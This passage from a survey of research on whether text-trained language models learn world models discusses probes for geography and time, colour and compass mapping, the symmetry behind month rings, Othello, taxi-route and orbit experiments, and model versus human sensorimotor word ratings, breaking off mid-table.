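Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference to accuracy, so the model seems to compute a place's rough location whenever it processes the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark.

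They also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has no map, only a separate marker for each country. A probe could assign the French marker the latitude of central France, the Peruvian marker the latitude of central Peru, and so on. It would score well on held-out towns, but the geography would come from the probe's training data, not from the model.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one whole country at a time out of the probe's training set. They measured error as the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to a town's true position than the town itself. For the 70B model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the town's country was left out, still far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The probe tended to place the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this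 as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that markers for regions larger than a country could produce the same result. For example, a marker for Scandinavia would let the probe place Norway near Sweden even if it had never trained on a Norwegian town.

The error rose less for dates. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119. Leaving out a borough of New York City raised it from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to the error from guessing.

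Another test left out one type of place, such as natural landmarks. The error rose modestly, from 0.11 to 0.15, so the model appears to use much the same coordinates for lakes as for cities. The error rose more in the same test on songs, films and books, from 0.16 to 0.27.

There is some evidence that the models use this information. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons whose activity tracked location or date. Fixing one such "time neuron" in the 7B model at different values changed the decade the model predicted for the release of a song, a film and a book. Among the predictions most damaged by switching off a "space neuron" was the word "Europe" at the end of a sentence about Mount Etna, whose probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. But switching off the time neuron mostly damaged predictions of song and album titles, with only a few dates among the worst cases, so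 the neuron does more than track time. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that these representations belong to a fuller causal model of the world. Different tests are needed to establish whether models have and use such a world model.

### Colours, directions and the positions of objects

Encyclopedias often print a city's coordinates, so a model may have read them, but text much less often states how different two colours look. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared language models' representations of 18 colour words with CIELAB, a colour space whose distances approximate how different colours look to people. They found a significant match using both representational similarity analysis (RSA) and a linear mapping, with shuffled colours as a control. Warm colours such as red and yellow matched better than cool ones,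 partly because of differences in how people use the words, such as how often they occur in set phrases.

These results don't show that a model could tell which colour is red. RSA can't detect whether the colour circle has been rotated, and a linear mapping is fitted using the right answers for some of the colours. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested how many answers a model needs before it can work out the rest. They used GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models, all trained only on text.

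Each direction was represented by a small grid of zeros containing a single 1, so a grid with its 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". The prompt contained labelled grids for one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the model then had to name a grid from another part, such as southwest. Each colour was represented by three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue a screen mixes to produce it. The prompt gave six basic colours and 57 shades close to one of them, and the model then had to name other shades.

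GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick rotated each world. "North" now meant east and "east" meant south, or every colour word moved to a new place while keeping its distances from the others. For pairs such as "left" and "right", they swapped the two words. Someone who is told that east is called "north" can work out that "south" means west. A model that relies on relations between words should likewise do as well in the rotated world as in the real one, but it should fail if the words are scattered at random. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on words that the prompt had not defined.

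| Words | Real world | Rotated world | Scrambled world | Guessing among words of that kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 was often wrong, but scrambling affected its performance while rotation hardly did. (The paper's text says GPT-3's accuracy on colours was over 40%, which doesn't match the paper's table.) The GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on directions.

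The colour result is weaker than it looks. The scoring accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red", and the prompt always included basic colours such as red and blue. A model could therefore do fairly well by naming the closest colour in the prompt, even in a rotated world. Patel and Pavlick report that requiring exact names lowered the scores but didn't change the pattern. The compass result doesn't have this weakness, because the prompt never contained the word the model had to produce.

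A text-only model may therefore encode how the words of a domain are related but not how the whole arrangement is oriented. A few examples can supply the orientation, much as a few grounded words can be enough to make the rest of Harnad's dictionary understandable. But these examples use grids and colour codes, which are also text, and Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that much of what people see can't be written down so compactly.

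Compass directions and colours stay the same from one text to the next, but a model must also keep track of arrangements that a single passage describes. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a small Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence states it, but the relations also had a spatial layout. In the few dimensions that best captured them, "left" pointed almost exactly opposite to "right", and the sum of "above" and "right" came within about 7 degrees of the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the model's full space of several thousand dimensions, that 7-degree gap grew to 67 degrees, so the neat layout occupies only a small part of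 the representation.

Tehenan and colleagues then added the direction for one relation to the model's internal numbers and asked where the object was. The model named the added relation in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to isolate because it is spread over several tokens, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. Adding the direction for "above" may also just make the model more likely to say "above", which would explain the successes more simply than a spatial model does. It would be more convincing to ask a question whose answer depends on the position without naming it, such as which of two objects would get wet if the other leaked.

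### Why the months form a circle

When researchers plot a language model's representations of the twelve months, the months form a ring in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shape follows from co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often words appear near one another. The proof covers word vectors, which are built only from these counts.

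1. Give each pair of words a score. Let *r* be how many times more often the two words occur near each other than they would by chance. The score is 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), which is close to the natural logarithm of *r*. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance scores 0.67, and an unrelated pair scores 0.
2. Training chooses the word vectors so that the dot product of any two (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results) comes as close as possible to the pair's score.
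3. Assume that the score for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same score as June and July, or as December and January.
4. Points on a circle have this property. Put one month at angle *A*, with coordinates (cos *A*, sin *A*), and another at angle *B*. Their dot product is cos *A* cos *B* + sin *A* sin *B*, which equals cos(*A* − *B*). It depends only on the angle between them.
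5. The real scores won't follow a single cosine. But any pattern that depends only on the interval round a cycle is a sum of cosines, one that completes a single cycle in a year, one that completes two, and so on. Each comes from its own circle, and a long vector can hold the coordinates of all the circles side by side. (This requires that none of the cosines has a negative weight. Karkada and colleagues relax that condition in an appendix.)
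6. Dot products determine a set of vectors completely, except for rotations and reflections of the whole set. So if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the scores, the months must lie on these circles.

The sizes of the circles depend on how fast the scores fall as the interval grows. On English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months fall roughly exponentially. Measure time so that half a year equals 1, and let σ be the interval over which the score falls to about 37% of its starting value. The radius of the *n*th circle is then proportional to

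*a*ₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²))

With σ = 1, the first three circles are as follows.

| Circle | Angle between neighbouring months | *a*ₙ | Variance, relative to the first circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30° | 0.43 | 1 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 90° | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Variance is proportional to the square of the radius, so the first circle has (1 + 4π²)/(1 + π²), or about 3.7, times the variance of the second. This ratio is exact for a continuous year, and with twelve points it is about 3.5. A plot of the two leading directions therefore shows a plain ring. Adding a third dimension shows part of the second circle, which bends the ring up and down twice a year into the shape of a Pringle.

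Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead of a ring, but the same kind of calculation predicts its shape. The actual curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles are about the wars that those years don't co-occur with neighbouring years in the usual way. Maps work similarly in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, a calculation using only the distances between states gave patterns that resembled the leading ones in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Longitude wraps round the Earth, so it should form a loop, and *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signs of one in representations of place names.

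The theory also explains why linear probes succeed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the waves, and with enough waves of different lengths, that sum can approximate a quantity that rises steadily, such as the year or the latitude. Doubling the number of waves roughly halves the theory's limit on the squared error for dates, while for maps the number must roughly quadruple to halve it.

Gemma's representations had similar shapes to those of the word vectors, along with some features that come from spelling. Gemma processes years digit by digit, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar, though a person probably wouldn't find 1835 much like 1735. Its strongest pattern for US states separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues had to set that pattern aside to see the geography. A text-only model has to predict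 spelling as well as facts, and this affects how it arranges dates and places.

### Removing the months from one another's company

If the ring depended on sentences that mention two months together, removing those sentences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues simulated this by setting the score of every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred near one another only by chance. They then computed new vectors with 1,000 numbers each for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a ring in the right order. The dot products between their vectors even came close to the scores that the experimenters had erased. (They left "May" out when working out the ring, because it is also a verb.)

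The ring survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the reverse. December ends up near January because both often occur with "ski" and words like it. If every vector could have 25,000 numbers, training could reproduce each score separately, including the false zeros, and the ring would vanish. With only 1,000 numbers, the vectors mainly capture patterns that many words share, such as the seasons. The experimenters had changed 144 scores out of 625 million, far too few to disturb a pattern of that size.

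Karkada and colleagues also derived the symmetry in step 3 from a simple model. In this model, each word is most common at some time of year and becomes rarer further from that time, and words are otherwise independent. How often two words occur together, averaged over the year, then depends only on the gap between their peaks. The time of year acts as a latent variable that explains many of the co-occurrence counts at once, even if no single sentence states it.

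They tested this explanation with a vocabulary of just the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words. With the scores between months again set to zero, the months still formed a ring. When the seasonal words were replaced with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, the months lost their order.

In the simple model, the time of year comes close to meeting the conditions of the natural latents theorem, so it is approximately a natural latent. Once the time of year is known, seeing some seasonal words doesn't help predict the others (mediation). If there are enough seasonal words, any large group of them should be enough to work out the time of year (redundancy). Real text meets these conditions less exactly, because skiing and Christmas are connected by more than the date.

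### Chords and stars

The argument about months also works for other symmetries. A symmetry here is a set of rearrangements that leave the co-occurrence scores unchanged, such as moving every month forward by one. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane proved a general theorem that determines which waves the word vectors must contain, given the symmetry.

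Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. If a composer treats all keys alike, moving every chord up by the same amount should leave the scores roughly unchanged. Turning the harmony upside down, which swaps major and minor chords, should also leave them roughly unchanged. Storan and colleagues took the scores that should be equal under these changes and replaced them with their average, and the result still accounted for 82% of the variation. The theorem then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor, in the order musicians call the circle of fifths. The vectors computed from the chorales matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

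Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that large language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, much as they appear in the sky. Storan and colleagues propose that this happens because how often writers mention two stars together depends on the angle between them. If so, the models' vectors for the stars should contain wave patterns on a sphere (spherical harmonics), ordered from slowly to rapidly varying. These patterns appeared in the expected order in five of the seven models. In the largest, Mistral Large 2, the slowest-varying patterns matched the true positions with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when the experimenters shuffled the stars.

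They looked for the same pattern in word counts from four stargazing guides and found a weaker match (0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled stars). They had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' word counts correlated with the stars' true positions, so some agreement was expected. In a sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long, the correlation was almost zero. A simulation suggested that word counts from 32 to 64 times as much text like the guides would match the language model's accuracy. The model could easily have trained on that much.

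The theorems apply to word vectors, not language models, and only to families of words whose scores have a symmetry. "Justice" and "mercy" may not belong to such a family, since no obvious rearrangement turns one into the other and leaves the rest of the language unchanged.

### Word counts and the world behind them

Probing results are less impressive given that a probe can also extract a rough map from word vectors, which can't read a sentence or answer a question. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, cite evidence that some properties of maps can be recovered from word co-occurrences. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined possible sources of a probe's signal in several well-known sets of word vectors. It found many ordinary words whose similarity to a place name tracks the place's latitude or longitude, with correlations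 of up to 0.45. These similarities sort places coarsely by country and region, which is the alternative that Gurnee and Tegmark could not rule out.

Language models' maps are more accurate than the early ones from word vectors, which Gurnee and Tegmark say covered only a few hundred well-known cities and gave fairly weak correlations. Some of that improvement may come from more text, as with the stars. A clearer difference is that a language model can use context. In Gemma, "May" on its own sits away from the ring of months, as it does in word vectors, but it moves towards its proper place when the prompt identifies it as a month. So a successful probe shows that text contains a map and that training preserved it, but not that the model can reason with it.

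The models still learn something about the world by learning these statistics. The word "ski" occurs near "December" because people ski when there is snow, and snow is seasonal because the Earth is tilted. Distant cities occur together less often because people trade with, travel to and fight their neighbours. Writers rarely set out to describe these patterns, but the counts of which words occur together reflect them. The ring of months still appears without any direct comparison between months, which is good evidence that a learner can recover structure that nobody wrote down.

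The same mathematics may apply to brains. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, fire in a pattern that looks like a few overlapping waves. Karkada and colleagues suggest that predicting an animal's next position from its past movements would produce such waves. If so, rats and language models could independently come to represent space in similar ways, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. So far this is only a suggestion, and similar waves would not show that rats and models share any richer concept of a place.

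The counts, though, reflect the world as writers describe it. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a study by Louwerse and Benesh, who recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*, so the method works equally well for a fictional place. It gets real maps right because people have measured the Earth and mostly agree about it. The counts also reflect where writers live. "Ski" is associated with December because most writers of English live in the northern hemisphere, whereas Australians ski in July. Similarly, the sphere of stars is the sky as it looks from Earth, where two stars that appear side by side may be hundreds of light years apart.

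## Tests of whether models use a world model

A probe can find a world model inside a language model even if the language model never uses it. To test whether networks use their world models, researchers have mostly studied small artificial worlds, such as a board game, a toy robot or a planet in orbit, where they know the true state at every step and can compare it with what the network does.

### What counts as a world model

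Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) proposed a definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, partly because they had seen heated arguments in which nobody could tell what the disagreement was. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera films the living room, a network turns the picture into internal numbers, and those numbers drive the motors. The network contains a world model if a simple formula, such as a linear probe, converts the internal numbers into a simplified state of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Three further conditions exclude uninteresting cases:

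- Learned: no equally simple formula can read the position straight off the camera picture.
- Emergent: the output doesn't already state the position. A network trained to report its position would have to represent it.
- Causal: if an experimenter changes the internal position, the robot moves as it would from the new one.

A world model can also be local, operating for only some inputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system. They also say it would take more work to show that the maps in Llama-2 are learned, because word counts contain rough maps too.

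The definition concerns a network's internals, not how well it performs. A program that looked up every position in a table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but it would be odd to say it had a model of the game. The definition also covers only the current state, so a network could satisfy every condition without coherently representing how actions change one state into another. So there are three things to test: whether a probe can decode the state, whether altering the state changes the output, and whether the network's states and transitions are consistent with one possible world.

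### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict the next move from the moves so far, using one token for each of the 60 squares that a player can fill. The training data didn't state that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the experimenters removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games.

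*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with an imagined crow that calls out legal moves while you play Othello. On its perch you find two kinds of seeds in the same arrangement as the discs on your board. The obvious test is to move a seed and see whether that changes the crow's next call.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A probe, which is a second, smaller neural network, could identify the contents of each square from the first network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when the first network was untrained. They then altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position,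 counting both missed and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network was not recalling similar games.

Linear probes had failed in that study, so the more flexible probe might have been computing the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. They reached only 75% accuracy for "black", "white" and "empty", but 99.6% for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc belonging to the player whose turn it is. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't adjust for that switch because it only computes a weighted sum. Adding the direction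 for "mine" to the network's internal numbers changed its predictions as effectively as the earlier study's method had.

Even this network doesn't rely on its internal board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full, correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Altering the internal board still changed the network's predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses both the board and some shortcuts.

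### A robot whose movements the text left out

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on 500,000 short programs for a robot on a small grid. The programs used five instructions, which moved the robot forward, turned it left or right, and made it put down or pick up a marker. Each program was preceded by five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after the program ran. The text never showed the grid between instructions. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

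The study used probes to predict three facts from the model's internal numbers as it wrote: which way the robot would now be facing, how far it would be from its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. A linear probe averaged 63% and the most flexible probe 82%. But the model might have stored only the list of instructions, and a flexible probe could learn to work out these facts by carrying them out.

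To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They then trained new probes on the same internal numbers to find where the robot would be under these rules. If those numbers recorded only the list of instructions, the probes should do equally well under either set of rules. The new probes did worse, at 53% for the linear one and 76% for the most flexible, so the model does represent something about what the instructions do. The drop of six points is small, though, and a probe that scores 76% with the wrong meanings is probably computing a good deal of the answer itself.

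Rinard told MIT News that the experiments weren't designed to show whether the model uses its simulation to solve the problems (*LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*). The result still counts against Bender and Koller's view of unit tests, because the model learned to use examples of what a program does just by predicting the next token, without a developer equipping it to recognise them.

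### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network's states and transitions are coherent. They trained networks on routes between intersections in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and one network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

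Vafa, Chen and colleagues prove that a network must have recovered the whole map if it gives exactly the right set of possible next tokens after every possible sequence. But a network can be nearly right about next tokens without coming close to recovering the map. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns take so long to fill.

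A better test relies on the fact that any two routes to the same corner must allow the same turns afterward. If a network allows a series of turns after one route but not after the other, no single map fits its answers. The table shows three networks' pass rates on this test and two older ones. It also shows how often the networks still reached the destination when the experimenters sometimes replaced their next turn with the legal turn they rated least likely.

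| Training routes | Top choice of next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same options after two routes to one place | Valid route, 1% of turns replaced | Valid route, 10% of turns replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 million shortest routes | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 66% | 6% |
| 31 million near-shortest routes | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 64% | 4% |
| 91 million random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

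The networks could do well on next turns because that test checks only their first choice. On a familiar route, going straight is usually legal, and a network can predict this without an accurate list of the other exits. The detours forced the networks to use those exits.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted the directions given by the network trained on random walks. It contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mistakes don't explain the flaws in the network's map.

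The same network nevertheless succeeded every time with detours on 10% of turns, and 93% of the time with detours on half. A single disagreement fails the test of two routes, so a network with a mostly correct map could still score 50%. The evidence against the other two networks is much stronger, because they also failed in practice.

The results for Othello were similarly split. The network trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. Large language models of the time also did badly on tests based on a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible (scoring 0.21 out of 1).

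### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only on planets' positions would learn the force or just the shape of the orbits. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' next positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then briefly trained it to predict the force on each planet. If the network had already been using Newton's law to predict orbits, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this new task.

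The model predicted forces poorly. The experimenters searched for formulas that matched its predictions in five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass, whereas Newton's law makes it proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The same search recovered Newton's law when the predictions came from a system that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

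Accurate predictions don't require a force. With the sun at the origin, every point (*x*, *y*) on an elliptical orbit satisfies

*r* = *p* − *ax* − *by*

where *r* is the distance from the sun and *p*, *a* and *b* are constants for that orbit. Three past positions give three equations, which are enough to find the constants and draw the rest of the ellipse. Kepler's rule that the line from sun to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times then gives the planet's speed at each point. Nothing in this calculation mentions force or mass.

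The force test is somewhat unfair because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly does, so the network can learn little about that mass from positions. This doesn't fully explain the network's failure, though, because three of the five formulas also left out distance.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the data was turned into tokens. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. At the start of training, the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Even after training, a linear probe of the tokens recovered position with an R² of only 0.86, and a network can't compute distances without accurate positions.

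Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates instead, with some random noise so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. They tried this on a simpler set of orbits. What the network learned then depended on how much of the past it could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
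| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network represented the orbit as Kepler did when given a long history of positions, and as Newton did when given a short one. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately over long ranges, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. These results come from probes, so they don't show that either network used the quantities the probes detected. Limiting the history to two positions also favored a Newtonian solution, since in Newton's mechanics the last two positions are enough to work out the next.

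### Physical quantities and motion in language models

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-14B, a general language model with 14 billion weights, to continue a string of numbers. The numbers gave the positions over time of three masses joined by springs. The model's forecasts improved as the history in the prompt grew from 32 to 512 time steps. Some of its internal numbers correlated with the system's energy, which the prompt never stated, and these correlations also strengthened with more history. The correlations were strongest in the middle layers and in larger models.

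Correlation with total energy is weak evidence by itself. Total energy stays constant throughout a run, so the 20 successful runs analyzed provide only 20 values, and the best of several thousand internal numbers could match those fairly well by chance. The model's numbers also tracked kinetic and potential energy, which is more convincing because these change from moment to moment. Song and colleagues also estimated how much each group of numbers contributed to the forecast. In successful forecasts, the groups that correlated more with energy contributed more, which was not true of the groups that merely tracked position. The researchers didn't alter the numbers that tracked energy to see whether the forecast changed, so there is no counterpart yet to the Othello interventions.

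*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that the best current models had near-perfect accuracy on well-defined, text-only physics questions after physicists corrected errors in the tests and the grading. The corrections raised the score on one benchmark from 61.0% to 87.2%. But *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) argues that accuracy can't show whether a model understands physics or has only seen similar problems before.

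Changing the laws of physics avoids this problem. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) put 11 models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws and let them run experiments. The strongest model passed about half of the worlds, and the models consistently failed when the explanation involved something hidden, such as an unseen kind of particle or an extra dimension. The model that predicted the motion best was not the one that explained it best, much as with the orbits. Most people would presumably struggle in these worlds too, so the failures are better evidence of the models' skill at science than of whether they have ordinary physical concepts.

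Other tests measure whether models can keep track of everyday situations, as people do all the time. In 2023, Kim and Schuster found that models trained purely on text, with up to 175 billion weights, failed to keep track of objects described as moving between boxes. That result was out of date by August 2026, as *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models with under a billion weights could track objects and did so better than people on natural stories.

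Simulating a whole world is harder for models. *World Agent* (2026) asked eight models to keep a fictional world consistent as events unfolded. Their scores fell steadily as the experimenters supplied less ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking which events caused which. Small errors also accumulate, and the survey *World Models* (2026) reports that language models used as simulators become substantially less accurate as they predict further ahead. Most of the strongest models tested in 2026 had also trained on images, so we can't tell from their successes what text alone provides.

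### Too little information or poor extraction

Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic about learning a world model from text. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite his 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, for the view that networks trained on prediction mostly mimic their data superficially. LeCun proposes instead a system with a dedicated part that learns to model the world, including the effects of the system's own actions.

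This position can rest on the claim that text contains too little information about the physical world, or on the claim that training a model to predict the next token extracts that information badly, however much there is. More text or new kinds of data might fix the first problem, and a different training method might fix the second.

The best argument against the first claim comes from Piantadosi and Hill, who use dynamical systems to argue that a narrow record of a system can hold enough information to reconstruct all of it. By Takens's theorem, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of a system with *n* changing quantities. A pendulum has two, its angle and its speed, so five readings of the angle are usually enough. But every reading has to depend on the system's state. Text meets this condition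 for the seasons, which influence thousands of words, but not for the exact feel of a saddle.

The orbit and taxi experiments aren't evidence for the first claim, although people sometimes cite them that way. The positions of the planets were enough to recover their accelerations, and the random walks covered the city thoroughly. The experiments show that a learner can have the information and predict well from it without organising it coherently. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues got a precise representation of force from positions alone by changing how the network learned.

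The Othello result gives only limited support to the claim that models can learn a world model from ordinary text. It shows that next-token training can find a hidden state when the data determine that state, as a list of moves completely determines the board. It doesn't show that ordinary text determines the states people care about. A written description of a kitchen, for example, leaves out nearly everything in the room.

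Models may also find it harder to learn a world model from data that people produce for a purpose. The taxi network trained on 31 million near-shortest routes did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, and both did far worse than the one trained on random walks. Human text is more like the sensible routes, because people write about what matters to them and seldom describe the wrong turns. But text covers an enormous range of purposes, mistakes and accidents, so it may leave out less than taxi routes do. On present evidence, poor extraction of information from the data explains failures in physics and navigation better than missing information does. Missing information is the better explanation where writers consistently leave something out.

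### Coherent models with different concepts

Even a network with a perfectly coherent world model could divide the world differently from people. The Othello network classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is, and researchers who looked for black and white nearly missed its representation of the board. This difference is harmless, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two schemes. Human players presumably think in terms of "mine" and "yours" as well.

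Models can also lose distinctions that people would keep. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello networks a little further to draw the board. The networks' boards were often wrong but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. A person trying to win would distinguish between such boards, because one can offer a much better chance of winning than another. The networks had grouped boards by what mattered for their own task, which supports the view that a learner's concepts depend on what it has to do as well as on the world that produced its data.

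The two orbit networks are the hardest case for concept convergence. They had the same design, learned from the same kind of data, and each had a compact, accurate way of describing an orbit, but one represented ellipses best and the other represented forces best. The natural latents theorem allows this because it doesn't restrict the form that shared information takes. Astronomers also moved from ellipses to forces in the seventeenth century, so a defender of natural abstractions can say that both descriptions are natural. But then the hypothesis doesn't predict which one a new learner will use.

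An accurate model of physics would also differ from most people's. In 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and colleagues published experiments in which many students predicted that a ball leaving a curved tube would continue to curve, but it actually travels straight. A model that had learned only Newton's laws would get this right, so it would not match the human concept of motion. Text contains both the textbook answer and much writing by people who share the students' intuition, so a language model could learn both. To find out whether it has the human concept, experimenters need to compare both its mistakes and its correct answers with people's.

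## Comparing models' word ratings with human ratings

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words, and researchers can give a language model the same questions. The comparison covers a whole vocabulary instead of one small world, and it measures how closely the model's answers match people's, whether or not people are correct.

Sensorimotor norms are average human ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through each sense or body part. For example, people rate how much they experience "flower" by smelling, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). The largest set, the Lancaster norms, has ratings of about 40,000 English words from 3,500 people. It covers six senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body, such as hunger), and actions with five parts of the body. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected similar ratings from Mandarin speakers for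 *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*. On average, the speakers rated "breakfast" 4.5 for taste and 1.0 for leg movements, and "longing" 0.55 for taste and 4.15 for interoception.

These averages hide some disagreement. People who see the word "table" on its own may think of furniture or of rows of data. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) put 112 ambiguous words into four sentences each and found that the ratings changed with the sentence. People also agreed less about actions than about the senses. Each person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at about 0.47 on average for actions and 0.64 for the senses. A model would therefore tend to match human ratings of actions less well, even if it understood both equally.

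### Four models and 4,442 words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) put such questions to two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two trained on text and images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. They used 4,442 words from the Lancaster norms. For comparison, they used the Glasgow norms, in which 829 people rated words on properties not tied to one sense or body part, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine the words are. Each model rated everything four times.

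At first, the models replied that they could not experience anything because they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each word.

They then correlated each model's ratings with individual people's ratings and checked whether these correlations were lower than the correlations between people. The table shows the number of dimensions on which the models' correlations were not detectably lower.

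| Dimensions | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 non-sensorimotor | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 16 of 28 |
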